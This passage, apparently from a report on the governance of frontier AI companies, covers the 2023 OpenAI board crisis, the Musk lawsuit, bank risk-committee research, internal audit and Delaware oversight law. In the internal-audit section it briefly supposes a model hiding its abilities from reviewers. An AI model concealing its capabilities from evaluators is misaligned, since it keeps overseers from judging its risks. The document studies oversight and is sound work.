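The delay costs $4.1 billion, but the company still has $17.4 billion and could wait more than two years longer. If it had started with $2 billion, it would have run out of money after about nine weeks, so its directors could not in practice have used their right to delay the launch for 90 days.

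Even the richer company misses its forecast, with revenue of $11.4 billion instead of $15 billion, a shortfall of 24%. If executives receive a bonus only when revenue reaches $14 billion, the delay costs them the whole bonus, although the company is in no danger. The board could remove much of the pressure to launch by agreeing in advance to lower the target whenever a safety decision postpones a launch. The adjustment would need to be automatic, because executives who had to ask for it afterwards might find it simpler to launch.

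Anthropic looks much more like the richer company. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash before the share offering at $131 billion. Losing all of that quarter's revenue would have used up about 13% of the cash.

Repeated delays would be harder to afford. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 48 times its third-quarter revenue, and the company can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. The 14-day rule slows that work, so following it while a competitor was ahead would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a six-week delay it could easily afford.

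## What leadership conflicts at AI companies reveal

A budget or a delayed launch shows what a company's leaders decided, but seldom who disagreed or what the directors knew at the time. Outsiders usually learn that only when the leaders come into open conflict. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, produced sworn testimony about the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, along with thousands of pages of other evidence. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) called the trial "a rare window" into the founders' disputes over investment and control.

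Many witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns a competing developer, xAI. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, said in an October 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and that the company was probably paying his lawyers. Altman was defending his job. Lawyers on both sides also chose which messages the jury saw.

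Companies without leadership conflicts leave hardly any public record of what their directors know. Alphabet's directors may learn more about dangerous models than OpenAI's did in 2023, or they may learn less and have never complained. The amount of embarrassing evidence about OpenAI therefore doesn't show that it was worse run than its competitors. If its board had never challenged Altman, the company would have looked calmer, and nobody would have had to testify about what the directors knew.

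### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three of them left during the year: Zilis, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd. That left three independent directors along with Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security.

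The departures made Altman's removal possible. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. That took five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six, and Sutskever and the three independent directors had four. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

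The four removed Altman on Friday, November 17, after telling him on a video call a few minutes earlier. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat, and within hours he and three senior researchers resigned from the company. One of the researchers was Aleksander Madry, the first head of the Preparedness team, so the dispute was not simply between safety staff and product staff.

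Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft had invested $13 billion since 2019 and supplied OpenAI's computing power, yet it had received little notice of the dismissal. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The directors agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline for a deal.

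The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever described a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. He opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

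By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research team of their own. About 97% of the staff (745 of 770 employees) signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to every employee. Sutskever signed it and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and Altman accepted an outside investigation, but he was back on the board by March 2024.

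OpenAI's old directors never lost a vote. Four of them remained after Friday, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still outvote him. They had as much legal authority to keep Altman out on Tuesday as they had to dismiss him on Friday, but using it might have left the company with about 25 employees.

OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which the executives considered contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled in testimony that Toner answered that allowing the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but he did not think these qualified. Toner's answer has some merit, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a particular company. But much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft,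 where no nonprofit board could have stopped it.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The planned sale priced their shares at nearly three times their early 2023 value. But money was probably not their only reason. Campbell, a former employee who had worked on safety, testified that she had understood his return to be the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Murati, who had given Sutskever most of his evidence against Altman, told the court she "was concerned about the company completely blowing up."

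Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's departure. This was a serious misjudgement, and the board's silence made it worse, because employees knew what they stood to lose and the directors had given them no specific reason to accept it.

### What the directors had not been told

In video testimony, Toner told the jury that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal. Zilis, a director at the time, recalled "extreme concern" on the board about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Her ties to Musk call for caution, but she and Toner agree on this point.

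Taylor and Summers responded in *The Economist* in 2024 to the complaint that directors weren't told about ChatGPT before its launch. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their answer is fairly good on danger, since a new chat window probably added little to the risk of catastrophe, but poor on oversight, because directors can't judge whether a launch is harmless if they don't know about it. The launch also brought OpenAI far more commercial pressure than it had faced before.

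Toner's complaint about safety procedures is more serious. In a 2024 interview, she accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's "small number of formal safety processes". She said this made it practically impossible for directors to know whether those processes worked.

The best-documented examples concern the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that approved models before release. Keach Hagey reported two of them in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In the first, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the reviewers had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that they had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the reviewers' approval. The independent directors heard about this when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor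 after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

The board meeting lasted six hours, so a count of hours or meetings would have made these directors look attentive. They were still unaware of a breach of the company's main safety procedure, because the people who knew about it didn't raise it. The directors learned of it from an employee they happened to meet in a corridor, not from the chief executive.

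In testimony quoted by *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley said the nonprofit's directors existed to oversee the business but did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that the information they received was good enough for informed decisions.

Some of the evidence against Altman is much weaker. Sutskever began a 52-page memo to the independent directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had collected material for about a year. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board in a matter concerning GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley also accused Altman of dishonesty about that model's launch.

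OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about this part of the memo. He conceded that the screenshots had all come from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her, but Sutskever could not say whether Altman's statement was false. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

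Sutskever had also suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain employees, but he did not know whether they had. He thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced. Secrecy was another reason not to interview employees. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he feared "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. If the directors had interviewed a dozen employees, Altman would probably have heard about it within a day.

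An internal audit team could have routinely compared what managers told the board with the reviewers' records. The directors could then have checked the claims about GPT-4 without revealing that they were thinking of dismissing anyone.

### A breakdown of trust or a dispute about safety

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions in March 2024. They found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker also recounts. They also concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

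Much of the testimony supports this reading. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner as saying that the directors had "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". In his memo, Sutskever wrote at length about how Altman treated other executives. Shear, whom the old directors had chosen, said at the time that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

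Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that the old board had been right to dismiss him would have been awkward for them. OpenAI also never released a full written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers treated the disputed safety approvals. Still, the lawyers saw documents that no outsider has seen, and they interviewed Toner and McCauley as well as Altman's allies.

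The review's conclusion and the former directors' complaint can be reconciled. Directors do not test models themselves, so they depend on the chief executive to tell them what the testers found. If they stop believing him, they lose their main means of overseeing safety, even if no particular model worries them. A lawyer could therefore truthfully conclude that a dangerous product had not caused the dismissal.

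That argument has limits, because almost any quarrel with a chief executive damages trust. Some of this quarrel was about jobs. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever complained in part of his memo that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors were also fighting over seats on the board. Toner had published a paper that autumn criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. McCauley accused Altman of misleading another director about McCauley's view on removing Toner.

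There is strong public evidence that OpenAI's directors lacked reliable information about safety, but much weaker evidence that Altman was hiding a specific catastrophic danger, and nobody has publicly identified one. When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

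Toner and McCauley argued for government regulation in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers rejected their account of events, but Toner and McCauley's case for regulation does not depend on whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission that he had funded with $38 million. Only two of his 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, remained by the time of the trial. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business.

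In response, Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). If this is true, Musk may have objected less to OpenAI being a for-profit company than to someone else running it.

The evidence of some witnesses both supported and weakened the case against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that on May 7 the jury heard from a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofits, who each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. But Campbell also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably inferior to OpenAI's. Zilis had been a plaintiff alongside Musk before she withdrew. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, OpenAI alleges that while she was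 still a director, she knew about Musk's plan for a competing company before it was public. If she did, at least one member of the board that complained about Altman's candour had a serious conflict of interest.

The case ended on May 18, 2026, without a ruling on any of this. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits.

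Musk sued in August 2024, and the jury's decision indicated that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years earlier, before August 2021. That was over two years before the board dismissed Altman, so the verdict is not evidence about whether Altman misled his directors in 2022 and 2023. The trial also did not examine how seriously OpenAI's leaders took long-term risk, because the judge had ruled that existential risk was outside its scope.

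Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The appeal may be hard to win because whether he sued in time was a question of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026). No ruling on an appeal was public by early December. OpenAI had also accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign", and the judge denied his request to dismiss those claims (PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*). Their current status is unclear.

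The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's share offering. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that the board endangered in 2023.

### The founders who left OpenAI and the ones who stayed at Google

Three years before the attempt to remove Altman, another group of OpenAI's leaders left over a disagreement. Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, resigned in December 2020, and he and several colleagues started Anthropic in 2021.

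Amodei has denied that he left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft. He has said that he and his co-founders had their own view of how to build AI safely, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. But in his memo, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair, though he admitted that he did not know exactly what they were. The split may well have been about both safety and power, since someone who thinks a company is handling a dangerous technology badly has good reason to want to run the company.

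Leaving OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders the authority they had lacked, and they used it to set up the trust and the safety policy. But they still faced commercial pressure. Anthropic has had to sell products and shares to pay for the computing power its research needs, although OpenAI wrote when Amodei left that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI, meanwhile, lost several of the people most likely to press its leaders on safety.

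DeepMind's founders tried to gain independence from Google without leaving it. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had negotiated for years for more autonomy. Among other ideas, they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

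DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it, supplied its computing power and covered its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019. That year its parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The researchers could have resigned, as Amodei did, but they would have needed someone else to fund their work. Google's refusal to give up control was also understandable, since few companies would do so after paying for a laboratory for seven years.

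DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has run a larger organisation since Google merged its other main AI laboratory into DeepMind in 2023. He may have more influence over Google's models than he would have had over a small independent laboratory. But Alphabet can overrule or replace him, whereas the structure he had sought would have limited Alphabet's control.

### A dispute that investors did not win

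Formal authority held up better in the 2025 fight over OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Investors had put a lot of money behind the plan, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could reduce its funding if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring by the end of the year. The plan's opponents were advocacy groups, Musk and twelve former OpenAI employees, who argued in an April court filing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

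California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit, but he and his Delaware counterpart were still negotiating with OpenAI when it agreed on May 5 to leave the nonprofit in control. Investors still got much of what they wanted, because the October restructuring gave them more conventional shares.

The attorneys general had several advantages over OpenAI's 2023 directors. Employees could not weaken them by resigning, and investors could not replace them. They negotiated for months, so the result did not depend on a single weekend. Most importantly, OpenAI needed their cooperation, because it could not safely restructure a charity's assets while two states were threatening to object. By contrast, it could have recovered from the old board's opposition by moving its staff to Microsoft.

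### Why OpenAI's board could not use its power

A board can dismiss a chief executive with a vote, but it needs other people's cooperation to run the company afterwards. In November 2023 Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had computing power and money, and it offered every OpenAI employee a job, so staff could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. If Microsoft had stayed neutral, far fewer of them might have signed the letter threatening to resign.

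Employees have this kind of power only when nearly all of them want the same thing. When a few safety researchers resigned in 2024, OpenAI let them leave and broke up their team. A board or trust that needs employees' support on a matter of long-term risk therefore has to persuade engineers and salespeople, many of whom own shares, as well as the safety staff.

Better preparation might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. They could have checked the memo's claims, agreed on a permanent successor and prepared a public explanation with at least one example. They could also have asked Microsoft whether it would keep supplying computing power under a new chief executive, although that would have risked warning Altman. Nobody knows whether this would have been enough. This is the only public case of a board removing the head of a frontier AI company against his will, and the board was inexperienced,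 so its defeat within five days is weak evidence about how an experienced board would fare.

Investors and employees may also resist a dismissal much more strongly than a delay. Removing Altman threatened a share sale and everyone's plans, while delaying one model by a month leaves the company and its leaders in place and preserves most of its value. This difference may explain why, as Zico Kolter told the same court, no one pushed back when OpenAI's safety committee asked for two formal delays. A board that uses limited powers like this early and fairly often would also learn whether managers tell it the truth before it has to decide whether to dismiss one of them.

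## What studies of other industries and expert surveys say about protective structures

OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test only from a chance conversation in a corridor. A risk committee, risk officer or audit team might have told them sooner. Other industries have used all three for decades, and researchers have studied whether they help. Most of the evidence comes from banks, and it is less encouraging than the popularity of these structures suggests.

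### When directors watch more closely

Researchers rarely get to see what a board discusses, but Tuggle, Sirmon and colleagues (2010) used hundreds of transcripts of board meetings in *Commanding board of director attention* to study how much attention directors gave to monitoring management. Directors monitored more when the company was performing worse than before, and less when it was performing better or when the chief executive also chaired the board.

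This is fairly sensible in an ordinary company, because poor results are often the first sign that managers are making mistakes. At an AI company, it could make directors relax at the wrong time. A model that can find unknown security flaws will probably also sell well, so the danger may grow as sales improve. Meta's board also has the other problem, since Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair.

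Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014) filmed three board meetings at each of two Australian companies over six months. They also read the minutes and interviewed and briefly surveyed the directors. Each director's participation varied from one agenda item to the next. Two companies are too few to generalise from, but the finding is another reason to distrust attendance records.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

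Banks are easier to study because many of them publish the same information, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Their index combines six facts about each bank:

- whether it has a chief risk officer
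- whether that officer is an executive
- whether the officer is one of the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one

Ellul and Yerramilli compared the scores with tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. In their 2010 draft, which measured tail risk slightly differently, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk, a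 large difference that is roughly enough to move a middling bank into the safest 27%.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so having one did not distinguish the safer banks from the others. But the officer's standing varied. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks. Anthropic would probably score highly on an index like this for making a co-founder its Responsible Scaling Officer, even though he also helped lead its research.

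In one study, banks whose chief executives gained more from swings in the share price tended to have stronger risk functions. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that an employer can reward other staff more strongly for results once someone is responsible for caution. The study does not show whether the pay incentives or the stronger risk functions came first.

Two other results are discouraging. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and the experience evidently did not lead them to strengthen those functions more than other banks did. Strong controls were associated with better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years, so a bank that invested in them could wait a long time for investors to reward it.

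Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 US banks, which lost an average of 38% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. Neither having a separate risk committee nor having the risk officer among the top executives made a significant difference. But banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the rest, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

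Advocates of independent risk officers would most like this finding to be true, but it rests on very few banks. Aebi and colleagues had reporting-line data for only 85 banks, most of them large. The risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result.

They also found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors from finance, did no better in the crisis and in some tests did worse. They attribute this to these boards pushing for higher shareholder returns and so accepting risks that looked profitable before the crisis. If they are right, a director who is independent of management can still want what investors want. Unlike ordinary independent directors at Alphabet or Microsoft, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are at least attempts to address this problem.

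### What happened when the law required them

After the financial crisis, the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. The committee had to have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and include a risk management expert. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. They had until 2015 to comply.

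*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that already had the committee and the officer in 2010 with banks that the law forced to add them. Both groups had to follow the rest of the Act, so if the committees worked, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had just added them. The paper also compares banks slightly above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks slightly below it, which did not need a committee.

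The researchers ran 120 versions of these tests on data up to 2018, using five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the tests, rose significantly in 14% and did not change significantly in the other 83%, according to their post *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Chance alone would produce about as many significant falls. The 2019 draft found that banks became less risky after the Act, but those that had to add a committee or an officer did not improve more than the others.

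The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that the growing focus on risk was unrelated to the new committees and officers.

The result is limited as evidence about catastrophic risk because the United States had no general banking crisis between 2011 and 2018. A committee that prevented only the rarest and worst losses would have had little chance to show an effect. A single risk committee and chief risk officer can also fail. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both in 2012, when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy.

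### Why volunteers and conscripts differ

Risk committees could look effective without doing anything. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 4% on a bad day and 50 bold ones each lose 6%. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones choose to set up a risk committee, and the committees change nothing.

| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Average loss on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a committee | 40 | 10 | 4.4% |
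| Without a committee | 10 | 40 | 5.6% |

If a law made the other 50 banks set up committees, their losses would stay at 5.6%. A researcher who compared the two rows would wrongly conclude that committees reduce losses by 1.2 percentage points.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain their result. Temporary caution still could, if it led a bank to strengthen its controls and cut its risks in the same year. They ran further tests and concluded that temporary caution did not fully explain the result, though they acknowledged that its effect is very hard to separate from that of the controls.

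Strong risk functions may also work only at banks that want them, since a reluctant bank can give its new officer a title but no influence. In that case, both findings would be right. The Dodd-Frank researchers lean toward this explanation because they measured whether a committee or an officer existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk function had.

Hiring a risk officer might even do harm. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring one. The sociologists attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless. An AI company could react the same way to a new safety committee.

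*Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) offers a more favorable explanation for the missing effect, arguing that a committee can be valuable to a bank without making it safer. Many large, complex banks set one up before the law required it, and interviews partly supported the theory. One of the researchers chairs a bank's board, and so has inside knowledge of the subject but is not a detached observer.

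That would benefit shareholders but do little to protect everyone else. A bank may want its committee to help it take the right amount of risk for its owners. But an AI company's owners would bear only part of the harm from an engineered pandemic, so the amount of risk that suits them could be far too high for the public.

### From banks to AI companies

The lesson about power should also apply to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to lending. In any industry, an officer whom managers can ignore is unlikely to stop a release. The advice about reporting to the board is plausible for the same reason, but the seven banks it is based on provide little evidence for it.

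The sizes of these effects can't be applied to AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli could use share prices to measure risk because a bank's shares fall when its risk-taking leads to losses. An AI company's shares might rise on the news that its model had gained a dangerous capability. OpenAI has no public share price, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly for only a few weeks.

Comparing accident rates would not settle the question either, because there are too few companies. Suppose six of twelve frontier developers have strong committees, and that these committees halve a company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Over five years, researchers should expect 0.6 catastrophes in the group without strong committees and 0.3 in the group with them. The most likely outcome is no catastrophes in either group, so researchers could not detect the effect of even a very effective committee.

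The biggest banks and their regulators took five years to put the Dodd-Frank rules fully in place, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. An AI company would have to wait far too long for good evidence about its own industry, so its directors have to rely on reasoning and imperfect comparisons.

A "risk appetite", an agreed statement of how much risk a company will accept, may still be worth borrowing from banks. *Risk governance*, a study of US banking groups, found that those whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed better, and it linked the practices to tail risk. SaferAI found risk appetite weak at every AI company it rated. An AI board doesn't have the decades of loans on which a bank can base its limit, so it would have to start with a rough limit and revise it as the science improves.

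### How directors choose between profit and harm

Protective structures matter less if directors would choose caution without them. In the most relevant experiment, the accounting researcher Jacob Rose gave 34 experienced directors of large US companies business decisions with ethical and social consequences. He reported in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007) that the directors recognised the harm their choices could do, but some chose the profitable course anyway because they believed the law required them to maximise shareholder value within legal limits.

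The sample was small, the decisions were imaginary and the directors ran ordinary companies, but the result is still useful for choosing between two remedies. Briefings and training should help if directors fail to see a danger, but changing their obligations should help more if they see it and feel obliged to put shareholders first. Rose doubted that more ethics teaching would do much. His experiment therefore gives some support to OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

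### How internal audit would work

The directors in Rose's experiment had the facts. Internal audit is meant to give a board facts that do not come through the chief executive. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a division of labour common in finance. Product teams manage the risks of what they build. Specialists, such as compliance and security staff, help and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check the work of both for the board.

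Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out the practical details. Take a rule that no employee may use a new model until a safety group has reviewed it. An audit of that rule would go roughly like this:

1. The head of internal audit ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan, usually for the next twelve months. The board approves it.
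2. The auditors list every model that staff have used since the last audit.
3. They collect the safety group's approvals and the access logs, and interview the people involved.
4. They compare the dates. If staff used a model on Monday and the group approved it on Thursday, somebody broke the rule.
5. They report the breach to the board and later check whether managers have fixed the cause.

None of this requires auditors to understand how the model works. Gomez and colleagues distinguish these governance checks from audits of the model and of the systems around it.

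| What the auditors examine | Examples | Cost | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous abilities; refusal of harmful requests | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | At a moderate pace |
| Governance | Approvals, warnings to senior staff, board oversight | Low | Slowly |

Governance audits are cheap and would catch breaches like the unapproved GPT-4 test, so they seem like the obvious place to start, but they are not enough alone. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had written procedures for handling security risks but failed to repair a known flaw that hackers then used. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed that failure.

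Gomez and colleagues note that companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year, while developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would arrive after about three releases. Even the faster reviews they suggest for emergencies take six to eight weeks, longer than OpenAI took with Astra. Internal audits can show directors whether the release process is working, but they will often be too slow to help with a particular release. But a company with three or four big releases a year can have its auditors check every one, whereas a bank's auditors must sample from millions of loans.

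The harder problem is finding auditors with enough expertise. An ordinary auditor can establish that a review took place, but not whether the reviewers asked the right questions about a model that may be hiding its abilities. A company could move people from its safety team into audit, but they might end up auditing their own work unless they waited a while before starting. It could hire an outside firm, but would then have to share some of its most sensitive secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists as needed.

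Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. As with the early bank studies, these links may not be causal, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also acknowledges that audits slow people down and that senior managers can capture the auditors. A chief executive who influences the auditors' pay or their next job could make them as reluctant to speak up as anyone else.

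Frontier companies show little sign of using internal audit for catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks covered particular models and security standards, but they found little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. This is consistent with SaferAI's low scores for internal audit. The yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy serves part of the same purpose, but an outside firm is less likely than a permanent team to learn of a problem and tell the board within weeks.

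### What experts recommend

Schuett and six colleagues surveyed specialists in the spring of 2023 for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers of very advanced AI should do, including whether they should set up a board risk committee, appoint a chief risk officer and have an internal audit team.

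Majorities agreed with nearly every statement, so the survey's ranking is more useful than its overall verdict. The most popular practices, with 98% support, included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models. These concern the model rather than the people who govern the company. The researchers chose whom to invite, and many of those people already worked on AI safety or governance. Respondents could also support every practice, because the survey did not make them choose between, for example, an audit team and twenty more safety researchers.

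For the 2024 paper *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts, including specialists in weapons and critical infrastructure, to rate 27 measures and pick the combination they preferred. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. A board could learn of problems through each of these without relying on managers, although none is itself a board structure.

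## What laws and courts make directors review

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered large banks to set up risk committees. Directors of AI companies face looser duties. Some come from Delaware company law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, and others from AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Delaware's courts were working out what directors must review long before the AI laws existed, but their most useful cases involve an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer rather than AI companies.

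### The oversight duty

Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks to them, and to monitor it. Directors can breach the duty by never trying to set up a system, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring what it reports. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case.

Shareholders seldom win these claims. Bad oversight harms the company, so the company's board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they convince a judge that too many directors face a serious risk of liability for the board to decide fairly. They must do this with specific facts, before they can demand evidence from the other side. Gross carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have known they were failing in their duty.

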